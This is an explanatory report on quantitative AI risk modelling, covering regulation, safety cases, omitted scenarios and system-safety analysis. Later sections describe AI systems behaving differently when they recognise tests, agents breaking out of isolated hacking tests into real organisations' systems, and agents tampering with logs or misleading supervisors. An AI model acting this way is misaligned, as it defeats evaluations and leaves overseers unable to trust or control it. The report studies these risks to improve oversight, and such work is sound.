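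False agreement is a particular problem when a risk model is meant to show where people disagree. Suppose half of experts think a safeguard would fail 90% of the time, and the other half think it would fail 10% of the time. A language model trained on both sides' writing might answer about 50% whichever expert it was asked to play. Its average would match the human average, so it would pass a test that compared only averages. But the risk model would show no dispute about the safeguard, and an analyst deciding what to study next would probably choose something else.

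If the same people are pessimistic about every step, multiplying the average answers for each step gives too low an overall estimate. This may have happened with the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises.

Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of estimates in the first round and by the differences between language models, because the spread after mediation is too narrow. This helps, but it can't recover a disagreement that all the language models average away in the same way. Their ransom example suggests it would be safer to try out the questions on a simulated panel first, so that the organisers can fix ambiguous ones with little effort. The organisers could then ask people who are known to disagree to estimate the most important parameters.

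## Can a developer and a regulator work from the same risk model?

A developer that estimates the risk of its own AI system has a reason to prefer a low estimate. A regulator has to decide whether to accept that estimate, usually with less information about the system. If both used the same risk model, the regulator could dispute a particular step instead of the whole conclusion. Current rules move them closer to sharing a model but do not fully achieve it.

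### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a risk model. Under Measure 3.3, developers that sign the Code must carry out "systemic risk modelling" for the most advanced systems, and they must also estimate the risks they model. They must use "state of the art" methods, which the Code does not define. In a workshop paper that draws on a discussion among 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on what the state of the art is. One developer might therefore submit a simulation and another a few pages of scenarios, and a regulator would have no agreed standard for rejecting either.

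California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable systems to define and assess thresholds for "catastrophic risk" and to publish their assessments and safeguards. As Jackson and colleagues summarise the law, a risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted development of biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

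The Californian definition sets how large the harm must be. Almost any capable system could conceivably contribute to such an event, so someone, for now mostly the developer, also has to decide what probability is too high.

### What developers have committed to

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyberattack thresholds in developers' published safety frameworks as of January 2026. Most of the thresholds describe a capability. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" level includes a system that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Other thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful" or "sufficient" uplift, which a developer can interpret as it likes.

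A few frameworks contained numbers:

| Developer | Quantity in the framework | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | A tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure | Cost of an attack |
| Meta | Automatic discovery of flaws that would take human experts a month or more to find | Difficulty of a task |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage | Size of the harm |
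| OpenAI, 2023 draft only | More than a twofold saving in an operator's time | Speed of an attack |

OpenAI later dropped its number, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why. None of these quantities is a risk tolerance, which would have to combine a size of harm with a probability and a period, such as "at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than 50 people." The thresholds compared generally lacked probabilities of any kind. The comparison also predates February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy around published risk reports (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

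Many frameworks also measure a new system against AI that is already available, so the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose each new system makes attacks 20% more likely to succeed than the last one did. No single release looks like a meaningful increase, but after five of them the success rate is about 2.5 times its starting value. A risk model with a fixed baseline, such as attackers without AI, would show the whole increase.

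### From phishing evidence to a threshold

In the same paper, Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to connect a threshold to evidence, with phishing as their example. Their sample threshold covers AI that changes attackers' methods so much that defenders cannot keep up, or that shifts the threat landscape rapidly or dramatically. They admit that this wording keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in developers' frameworks. The network is meant to replace the vague words with quantities.

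They narrow the threshold from attackers' methods in general to phishing, then divide phishing into measurable variables. For the realism and targeting of messages, they cite an experiment in which an automated system researched its targets and wrote to them. About 54% clicked the link, which matched the rate for messages written by human experts and exceeded the 12% for ordinary phishing. For automation, they cite a study in which an early version of ChatGPT's underlying system produced fake websites in 29 seconds on average, but succeeded in only 31% of attempts. For volume, an industry group counted 1.13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020.

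In the experiment with the 54% click rate, a language model also detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. The network therefore needs variables for defenders' use of AI as well as attackers'.

The paper's illustrative network ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. The AI system's skill with language and the employer's email filter are among the variables that feed into this. The numbers below are invented, and show how the calculation would go from there:

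| Quality of the message | Email filter | Chance that an employee opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Strong | 5% |
| Expert | Weak | 40% |
| Ordinary | Strong | 1% |
| Ordinary | Weak | 12% |

Suppose evaluators think it 60% likely that the system writes at expert level, and 70% of employers have strong filters. The chance that an employee opens a given email is then 11%. If a new test shows that the system writes at expert level, the chance rises to 15.5%. A regulator who had set the intolerable level at 15% would require a response, such as closer monitoring, another safeguard or a restriction on release. If the share of employers with strong filters later grew to 80%, the chance would fall to 12%, even though the AI system had not changed.

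Unlike a pure capability threshold, this threshold takes defences into account. But it gives a developer credit for filters that other people install and maintain. If those people stop updating the filters once the system is in use, the release becomes intolerable again.

The weakest step is turning evidence into probabilities. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for converting evaluation results into the numbers used in a network. A 54% click rate among the participants in one experiment does not measure how often hospital staff would click. The fourfold rise in attacks began before most criminals had access to generative AI, so only part of it can be due to AI. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products, and therefore recommend combining sources.

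They suggest several ways to check a network before anyone relies on it. One is to enter what people knew before a real incident and see whether the network would have predicted it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a criminal with little technical skill had used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in a month, and later that a state-sponsored group had let AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A network that rated such operations very unlikely just before these reports would need repair. Two incidents are too few to show that a network is accurate, but they could reveal that it is badly wrong.

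### A workbook with bands of risk

Wisakanto and colleagues have built a workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators that is less demanding than a Bayesian network. Assessors use it to work through the ways an AI system could cause harm, and they must record their reasons.

The assessors start with one feature of the system, such as its planning ability, its knowledge of biology or its access to the internet. They ask what could go wrong if that feature were as strong as it could plausibly become while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm from the system either doing something dangerous well or failing at something it should do. They then turn each serious possibility into a scenario with a causal chain and a probability for each link.

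They then rate the scenario's severity and likelihood. Severity has six levels, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic", and the upper limit of each level is between 34 and 233 times that of the level below. Likelihood has nine bands. The highest covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the lowest covers odds longer than 1 in a trillion. The workbook converts each combination of severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9.

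Wide bands prevent false precision, but they can hide disagreement. A developer and a regulator could both choose the top band for a scenario that one thinks is 10% likely and the other thinks is 45% likely, and still disagree about whether the risk is above a threshold of 20%. The bands are better for finding scenarios that deserve a detailed risk model than for settling close cases.

When assessors work as a team, they compare and revise their estimates using a form of the Delphi process, but they don't have to agree. The workbook keeps the highest estimate that is still well justified, because Wisakanto and colleagues are more worried about underestimating a risk than overestimating it. The earthquake committee of 1997 would instead have weighted an unusual estimate according to its support among experts.

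Keeping the highest estimate tends to overstate the risk. Suppose five assessors judge independently, and each is equally likely to choose the right band, the band above it or the band below it. The highest of their five answers will be too high 87% of the time. Discussion should remove some of these errors, but a larger team will still tend to report a higher risk than a smaller one. A developer could therefore lower its reported risk by appointing a small team of like-minded people.

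The summary, which Wisakanto and colleagues call a report card, also shows the highest risk level found in any scenario. This prevents many harmless scenarios from obscuring a dangerous one. However, a safeguard that made nine out of ten scenarios much safer would not change this figure if it left the worst scenario unchanged. To see the improvement, a regulator would have to read the accompanying log, which lists every scenario with its assumptions, evidence and possible biases.

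The workbook offers eleven assessment protocols of different depth, so two report cards are comparable only if the assessors used the same protocol. The workbook was still an early test version when Wisakanto and colleagues described it in 2025. Experts who reviewed it liked how it breaks up scenarios and documents uncertainty, but they did so before any test of whether different teams reach consistent results, which Wisakanto and colleagues leave to future studies. Without such studies, a regulator cannot know how much of the difference between two report cards comes from the AI systems and how much from the assessors.

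### A dispute over one number

Suppose a developer wants to release a system that is good at hacking. The developer and the regulator agree that the release should add no more than a 1% chance per year of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion. They also agree on every parameter but one:

| Parameter | Developer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups per year that seriously try to misuse the system | 40 | 40 |
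| Chance that a group gets past the safeguards | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that the system's help then makes an attack succeed that would have failed | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that such an attack costs over $1 billion | 1% | 1% |
| Added risk per year | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The last row is the product of the other four. For risks this small, the product is almost the same as the chance of at least one attack. It reaches 1% when the disputed parameter is 50%, so the developer and the regulator can disagree about the parameter's exact value as long as they agree on whether it is above or below 50%.

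The developer and the regulator should first check that their estimates measure the same thing. The developer may put the chance of failure at 10% because one in ten harmful requests got through in a test, while the regulator may be estimating the chance that a criminal group eventually succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of working, a group that tries 15 times has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once, so both figures could describe the same safeguards.

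If the developer and the regulator both mean a group with a month to try, each can ask the other for evidence. The regulator could ask who the developer's testers were, how long they had, and whether they could open new accounts after the developer blocked the old ones. It could ask for records of real misuse, including how long the developer took to notice it. It could also ask whether the testers shared successful methods, as criminals do, because one published trick might let every group through at once.

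The developer could ask which incidents support the regulator's 80%, and whether the attackers faced safeguards like the ones the developer plans to use. If the incidents involved older systems or ones that anyone could download and modify, they would provide little evidence about this release. The developer could also ask what test result would bring the regulator's figure below 50%. If no result would, better safeguards cannot settle the dispute, and the developer can fairly complain.

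Suppose the developer and the regulator agree to hire 20 independent teams, give each a month and a realistic budget, and count how many get past the safeguards. The developer expects two to succeed and the regulator expects 16. Each is about as confident as if they had already seen the results of ten such teams. We can represent their views as Beta distributions, with a = 1 and b = 9 for the developer and a = 8 and b = 2 for the regulator. Each success adds one to a, each failure adds one to b, and the new estimate of a team's chance of success is a/(a + b).

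| Teams that succeed | Developer's new estimate | Regulator's new estimate | Added risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 17% | 40% | 0.3% and 0.8%: both accept the release |
| 10 of 20 | 37% | 60% | 0.7% and 1.2%: they still disagree |
| 16 of 20 | 57% | 80% | 1.1% and 1.6%: both reject the release |

The developer and the regulator will reach the same verdict if seven or fewer teams succeed, or if 15 or more do. If eight to 14 succeed, they will still disagree. With 100 teams, they would disagree only if 48 to 54 succeeded, but the test would cost five times as much. They could also agree beforehand on what to do if the result leaves them in disagreement, such as releasing the system only to vetted customers.

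The example is easier than most real cases because the developer and the regulator accept the same structure and disagree about a parameter that people can test safely. The 1% chance that a successful attack costs over $1 billion would be much harder to test. They could both be wrong about it, but because they agree, the exchange would not prompt either to question it.

### How a risk model can support a safety case

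Many proposals for regulating AI rely on a safety case, which Wisakanto and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given context. A developer writes it mostly in prose. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each of which rests on further claims or on evidence such as test results.

In the example, the main claim would be that the release adds no more than a 1% annual chance of a billion-dollar attack. The claims under it might be that safeguards stop at least half of serious groups, that the system rarely turns a failed attack into a successful one, and that few successful attacks cost that much. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues recommends using risk models in this supporting role. The safety case then explains why the risk model's results justify the decision.

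Wisakanto and colleagues warn that one weak claim can invalidate a whole safety case. A risk model can show how much that claim matters. If the safeguards in the example failed completely, the added risk would be 2%, which is twice the limit. If the developer had shown that the system makes only 2% of attacks succeed, instead of 5%, the added risk would be 0.8% even without safeguards, which is within the limit. The regulator could then focus on the evidence for the claim about attacks.

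A safety case can in turn contain things that a risk model leaves out. If a developer argues that its system cannot complete some essential step of an attack, the risk model would only include a low probability for that step. In the safety case, the developer has to explain what the testers tried and why their failure is informative. If 300 independent attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce 300 failures in a row 5% of the time. The calculation applies to real attackers only if the testers were as skilled and persistent as those attackers. Wisakanto and colleagues expect that testers will often fail to draw out everything a system can do.

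They also object that developers, needing to build a convincing argument, are tempted to define the context narrowly. A developer could argue that a system is safe on its own servers and say nothing about what happens if someone steals a copy. Quantifying the safety case would not fix this, because the risk model would leave out the same theft. A reviewer has to look for missing scenarios separately, and the workbook's review of a system's features is one way to do it.

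### Who builds the risk model and who checks it

Even with an agreed structure, a developer can choose favourable inputs. In the example, the regulator's figures give an added risk of 1.6%. Lowering each of the four parameters by 30% reduces this to 0.38%, well within the limit, yet each change on its own could look like a reasonable difference of opinion. One protection is to fix the structure, data sources and threshold before anyone sees the test results. Jackson and colleagues note that thresholds set in advance will probably need simpler and more repeatable risk models than open-ended research does.

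Some participants in their workshop argued that developers should have to produce at least the baseline risk models, and that outside evaluators should test, challenge or extend them with their own information. This would put the cost on the company that wants to release the system, and would draw on that company's knowledge. It would also let the company draw the first version of the tree, and reviewers may find it easier to question the branches they see than to think of missing ones. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by sketching its own scenarios before reading the developer's.

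The workshop paper also warns against letting an organisation audit a developer it has previously sold services to. An auditor that hopes for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to study the random assignment of evaluators, which would stop a developer from picking a friendly one. Random assignment would work only if there were enough qualified evaluators to choose from, and workshop participants said both risk modelling and AI evaluation were short of resources.

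These governance proposals come from discussion and have not been tried. Several people who wrote the workshop paper, including Wisakanto and members of the SaferAI team, also build or promote AI risk models, so their judgement that such models deserve a place in regulation carries less weight than their frank account of the difficulties.

Auditors need details, but a detailed risk model of a cyberattack or a biological weapon could help an attacker. The workshop's participants favoured tiered disclosure. The public would see the general findings, while trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and parameters, with access depending on their security clearance and legal role. The participants also thought the structure of a risk model is often more useful to share than its numbers, which may be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

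However, tracing disagreement requires the probabilities. Outsiders who see only the structure can point out a missing step, but they cannot tell whether the developer put the chance of bypassing its safeguards at 10% or 80%. A regulator could partly solve this by publishing how much each step contributes to its disagreement with the developer, without publishing the probabilities themselves. In the example, the public would learn that the whole eightfold gap came from the safeguards step.

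Disclosure can also put a developer at legal risk. If it reports a dangerous scenario before it has a remedy, a later victim might use the report in court as proof that the developer knew. Participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect people who report in good faith, since otherwise the safest legal course may be to write nothing down. Such rules would need limits, so that filing a report does not excuse a developer for releasing a system it knew to be dangerous.

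Some participants wanted companies to report incidents to a body outside both government and industry. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because companies were reluctant to share data directly with their regulator. NASA is a government agency, so the precedent suggests that independence from the regulator may matter more than independence from government.

For an overview of many risk models, participants considered a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of independently built climate models. They noted that its consensus process lets governments that want low estimates apply pressure, and Jackson and colleagues say that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. AI developers and the countries that host them would have similar reasons to want low estimates. A smaller expert body might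 work faster, but companies might not trust it with their data.

Whoever holds the risk model also has to keep it current. Participants mostly thought that a fixed schedule was not enough and that new evidence should also trigger updates. A much more capable system, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption would each be a reason to revise the model. To notice such changes, the people in charge need a list of the assumptions behind each parameter and access to incident reports and records of how customers use the system. If a developer replaced its system in January and the regulator reviewed the risk model only in December, the regulator would rely for most of the year on estimates for a system no longer in use.

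## Which safety-relevant uncertainties do the models leave out?

An up-to-date risk model can still be wrong in ways that its ranges do not show. A Monte Carlo simulation varies the model's parameters, but not the analysts' list of scenarios, the connections between steps, or the assumption that next year's attackers will behave like last year's. Someone who relies on the resulting distribution may therefore be overconfident, even if every expert gave sensible answers.

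### Scenarios that nobody modelled

SaferAI's cyber study covered nine scenarios out of 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, so its total leaves out any risk from the other combinations. In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current methods effectively give a lower bound on the risk. Even in cybersecurity, where analysts have good catalogues of attacks, coverage is partial, and nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough.

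A lower bound on risk can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% chance per year of a billion-dollar attack. If the modelled scenarios add up to 1.6%, the risk is too high whatever the missing scenarios add. If they add up to 0.4%, the regulator does not know whether the missing scenarios add 0.1%, which would keep the total under the limit, or 5%, which would not. This reasoning also requires the estimates for the modelled scenarios to be accurate. The cyber study assumed that defenders would not improve their defences, which pushes its estimates up, while leaving out scenarios pushes them down, so its totals could be above or below the true risk.

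An analyst can rank safeguards without knowing the total risk. If one safeguard removes 0.3 points of modelled risk and another removes 0.1, she can prefer the first as long as she assumes that the second would not reduce risk much more than the first in the scenarios she left out.

Some omissions come from the method itself. The cyber study estimates how much AI increases the number and success of existing attacks, which does not work for an attack that nobody has tried. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control equipment of a uranium plant. Without AI, the numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, so multiplying them still gives zero. Experts would instead have to guess absolute numbers with nothing to start from. Murray and colleagues say that analysts need a different approach for threats that nobody has yet imagined. In their separate paper on the general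 method, they also do not claim to cover harms that spread gradually through society, such as disruption of the labour market.

Rare, very large losses are easy to miss too. The cyber study asks experts for the average damage per successful attack and relies on them to factor in catastrophes themselves. If 99% of successful attacks cost $100,000 and 1% cost $50 million, the average is $599,000, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the rare attacks. An expert who pictures an ordinary attack will estimate about $100,000. Murray and colleagues think modeling the extreme losses separately would probably be more accurate.

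Lewis's reviewers accepted in 1978 that nobody can prove a list of accidents complete, but analysts can roughly estimate how incomplete it is. An analyst could check how many of last year's incidents fit one of her scenarios. She could also use the method ecologists use to count fish, in which they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose two teams working separately list 20 and 15 scenarios, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so its 15 are probably about half of all there are, which suggests a total of 30. The two lists together contain only 25, so about five are missing. The estimate will be too low if both teams think of the same obvious scenarios, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the missing ones are.

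### When the model itself is wrong

Even for a scenario on the list, the reasoning behind the probability may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

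Suppose the report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of a catastrophe is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so improving the calculation behind the first would barely change the result. Looking for flaws in the argument would be far more useful.

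One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. They also examine a safety argument for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which some people feared could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%.

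The argument relied on the Earth and the stars having survived similar natural collisions, but people can only observe this from places that have survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw was harmless, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

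Omissions from other models have caused harm. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the lithium-7 reactions that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers could not have found the omission by widening the ranges on the reactions already in their model.

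This problem affects very small probabilities most. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who had studied the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number. One can accept that the collider is safe and still think that the figure leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong.

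A flaw in the argument behind an estimate could also mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. For larger estimates, the correction is small and can go either way. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Carlsmith's argument for his original 5% estimate is badly flawed. The overall figure falls to 4.6% if the risk given such a flaw is 1%, and rises to 6.5% if it is 20%.

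The correction is much larger for the lowest estimate among Carlsmith's reviewers, 0.00002%. Someone who accepts that figure but allows a 1% chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if so, ends up at about 0.01%, 500 times as high. A sceptic could reply that the risk would be tiny even if the reasoning failed, perhaps because most predicted catastrophes never happen. That may be right, but the low estimate then depends almost entirely on this general argument, and a critic should dispute that argument instead of the individual steps.

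Ord and colleagues recommend backing up one argument with others that do not depend on it. Physicists did this to address the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. In case that was wrong, they had a second argument about its electric charge, and a third based on the survival of dense old stars despite ages of natural collisions. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of a flaw and fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if half of each argument's chance of a flaw comes from a theory they share, the chance that both fail is about one in 2,000.

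An AI developer might argue that its system cannot carry out an attack, that its safeguards would block an attempt, and that its staff would notice one. If all three claims rest on the same tests, a fault in those tests could undermine all of them.

### Errors that point the same way

Parameters can share a source of error in the same way. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an analyst is unsure whether each has a 10% or a 90% chance of succeeding and considers both equally likely. Her average for each step is 50%. If the five uncertainties are independent, the average chance that all five steps succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all depend on the same unknown, such as how useful AI is to attackers in practice, then either every step has a 90% chance or every step has a 10% chance, and the average is (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2, or about 30%.

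| Average probability | Uncertainties independent | Uncertainties move together |
|---|---|---|
| All five steps succeed | 3% | 30% |
| At least one of the five succeeds | 97% | 70% |

The bottom row applies if the five are alternative routes instead of steps, as under an OR gate. Shared uncertainty then lowers the combined probability, because the routes tend to fail together. An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will underestimate the probability of long chains and overestimate that of sets of alternatives. This error is separate from the multiple stage fallacy, which concerns how people answer the questions, because it can occur even when every answer is reasonable.

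Uncertainties about the different parameters in an AI risk model are probably correlated to a large extent. For example, Jackson and colleagues observe that an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is likely to also be good at helping it evade detection. Yet most current risk models treat the parameters as independent. The usual defence is that someone would have to estimate a correlation for every pair of parameters, and these estimates may be so uncertain that including them would not improve the model. Jackson and colleagues take this as a reason to use fewer parameters.

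An easier solution is to add one variable for the shared cause that affects every step, as the security budget did in the hospital example. The cyber study does this in part, because a higher benchmark score changes many parameters at once. But all the experts might overestimate how well skill at hacking exercises carries over to real attacks. Their estimates would then be too high at many steps, and comparing the experts with each other would not reveal the error.

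### Attackers, defenders and AI systems that react

People change their behaviour in response to the things a risk model measures. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month at a new kind of fraud, and 10% succeed. If this continues, there will be 1,200 successes in a year. But success attracts imitators, and attacks prompt victims to defend themselves. If attempts grow by 20% a month while the success rate falls by 20% a month, there will be about 970 successes. If the success rate falls by only 10% a month, there will be about 1,900. The starting figures are the same in each case, so better data on the first month would not help choose between these forecasts.

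A Bayesian network cannot contain loops, but an analyst can represent feedback by giving each variable a separate copy for every month, so that January's attacks affect February's defences, which affect March's attacks. Jackson and colleagues consider this feasible but warn that it needs many more parameters. Another option is agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many attackers and defenders who follow set rules and respond to one another. The modeller has to justify those rules, and there is little evidence on how quickly criminals or security teams adapt to AI.

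Murray and colleagues leave out defenders' reactions on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. This simplification is reasonable for the next few months but doubtful for the next few years. They also acknowledge that criminals can change the structure of an attack. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both steal and encrypt its victims' files, but now increasingly only steals them. The cyber study's ransomware scenarios include both theft and encryption. If other groups follow Cl0p, analysts will have to remove the encryption step rather than estimate it better.

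AI systems may behave differently when they are being tested. If they can tell tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report they now do more often, test results can provide almost no evidence of safety. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a system has some dangerous tendency, and that a system with the tendency would show it in half of all tests. If they run ten tests and don't see it, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the system has the tendency to about 0.01%, but only if the system doesn't hide the tendency when it recognizes a test.

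Now suppose that a system with the tendency has a 30% chance of recognising the tests and behaving well in all of them. After ten clean tests, the chance that it has the tendency is 3.2%, roughly 300 times as high. After a thousand clean tests it is still 3.2%, because more tests of the same kind cannot rule out a system that recognises them. The evaluators would need other evidence, such as records of how the system behaves in real use, or tests so realistic that it cannot tell them from real use. Jackson and colleagues welcome a move towards more realistic tests, including the simulated computer networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to evaluate hacking.

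A similar worry applies to the language models that stand in for human experts, because they belong to the same family of systems as the ones whose risk they help estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models could give biased estimates, possibly for strategic reasons. They want human oversight and checks against outside data, but they do not conclude that analysts should stop using the models.

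### The path that the 2026 incidents took

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents taking hacking tests had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic said its tests had been set up incorrectly. METR investigated the OpenAI case and found that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that hundreds had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. No criminal or spy started the attack in any of these accounts.

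All nine scenarios in SaferAI's cyber study begin with a human attacker, so no change to the numbers would have produced an attack without one. The phishing network that Jackson and colleagues proposed also concerns criminals and the employees they deceive. Carlsmith's chain does include AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, but it concerns systems in use and counts only failures that cost over $1 trillion. Incidents that begin in a badly isolated test are evidence about some of his premises, but they are not a step in his argument. The main path through MTAIR's map runs through rapid AI improvement and a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, not through a badly isolated test.

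The workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues came closest to covering this risk, because a careful team using it to examine a system's internet access might have thought of the right scenario. But the workbook only prompts the team to look, so the team would still have had to come up with the scenario itself. None of these works sets out every step from a faulty test to a break-in and gives each a probability, though developers may have done so privately.

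The cyber study can fairly leave out loss of control, because its title and methods make clear that it is about misuse. But a regulator could mistake it for an estimate of all the cyber risk from an AI system. Jackson and colleagues also note that analysts of cyberattacks can start from MITRE's catalogue of what attackers do, and that no equivalent exists for loss of control.

Now that the path is known, an analyst can easily add it to a model. Suppose a developer runs 500 hacking tests a year. In 2% of them somebody has left a connection to the outside, in 10% of those the agents use it, and in half of those nobody stops them before they break in somewhere. That gives an average of 0.5 break-ins a year.

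The event tree leaves out what determines these numbers. Suppose managers, worried about a competitor, tell the team to finish its tests in half the time. Staff check the connections less carefully, so 6% of tests are faulty, and they watch the agents less closely, so 80% of the attempts go unnoticed. The expected number of break-ins rises to 2.4 a year. The event tree shows two unrelated parameters getting worse because it does not include the managers' decision that caused both changes. The analyst could add a variable for time pressure, but only if she thinks of it, and a developer's staff may be reluctant to estimate frankly how their own managers affect safety.

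### Looking for inadequate control

System safety, a branch of engineering, starts from these organisational causes. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of its pioneers, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the managers, regulators and procedures around a machine. An accident happens when that system fails to keep a hazardous process within safe limits, even if every part works as intended. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another processed them as metric. Ord and colleagues class this as an error of calculation, but a system safety analyst would ask why there was no check between the two programs.

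In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies this view to the first *International AI Safety Report*. He argues that the report concentrates too much on technical fixes and that people confuse an AI model's reliability with safety. The 2026 incidents illustrate the difference. If somebody has connected an agent to the wrong network, the agent is more dangerous when it completes hacking tasks reliably than when it often fails.

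Interactions between AI systems can also cause harm when no part is faulty. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, study behaviour that arises from many agents together and that nobody could deduce by studying each agent alone. One of their scenarios is herding among AI agents that trade electricity. Suppose 100,000 homes each have an agent that charges a 5-kilowatt battery whenever the price drops below a certain level. When it does, they all start charging within seconds and add 500 megawatts of demand, about as much as a medium-sized power station supplies. If this caused a blackout, an analyst using a fault tree to trace it back to broken components would find none in the homes, because every agent was doing its job.

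Leveson's method for finding such problems is called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first lists the losses and hazards she wants to prevent. She then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. She checks each instruction against four standard ways it could be unsafe, then looks for reasons why that might happen. The table applies the four ways to an invented hacking test in which agents must not affect anything outside the test.

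| How control can be unsafe | Example | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary instruction | Staff do not cut the connection when agents leave the test | The logs do not record outside traffic |
| Somebody gives an instruction that creates a hazard | An engineer opens a connection so that agents can download software | She believes that it reaches only one approved site |
| The instruction comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff start the agents before checking the isolation | Managers have shortened the schedule |
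| The control ends too soon or lasts too long | Monitoring stops at six o'clock while the agents keep running | Nobody has responsibility for the night |

The result is a list of requirements. For example, the agents must not start until somebody has tried and failed to reach the internet from inside the test. The list doesn't require probabilities, because an analyst can see that nobody is checking the connection without knowing whether it will be faulty in 2% or 6% of tests.

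An essay named after Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* applies the method's logic to loss of control over AI. Its author modelled such risks at the UK's AI Safety Institute in 2024, starting from one of Leveson's generic diagrams. In the essay's simplified diagram, an agent answers to the people who deploy and monitor it, those people answer to company leaders, and courts, regulators and the public oversee the company. Each controller needs to observe what is happening, understand it, decide well and be able to act. A developer whose logs have been falsified cannot observe what is happening, and a regulator with too few staff may not understand it. Even a capable regulator may act too late, because safety standards can take years to change, as Leveson notes.

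Unlike a valve or a pump, AI can affect the people who are supposed to control it. An agent could tamper with the logs or mislead its supervisor. AI companies could use AI to lobby against oversight. If AI takes over much of the research inside a company, fewer employees will be able to notice and report dangers. The essay therefore describes loss of control as a series of failures that each make the next more likely, with no single decisive moment. A one-way chain of probabilities represents this process poorly.

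STPA produces many requirements but does not rank them by priority, and it cannot show whether a risk is above or below 1% a year. It can also miss hazards because it relies on the analyst to draw the control structure, and she may not know that the test network shares a server with another team. The essay does not compare STPA's results with those of other methods, so its advantage for AI is plausible but not demonstrated. An analyst can combine STPA with probabilistic modelling by using STPA to find paths such as the one in the 2026 incidents, then estimating probabilities for the paths where she has some evidence.

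### Comparing several risk models

Since every risk model leaves something out, Jackson and colleagues recommend using an ensemble of several models built on different assumptions. If the models' results agree, an analyst can be more confident in them. Weather forecasters combine models this way and give more weight to those that have predicted well.

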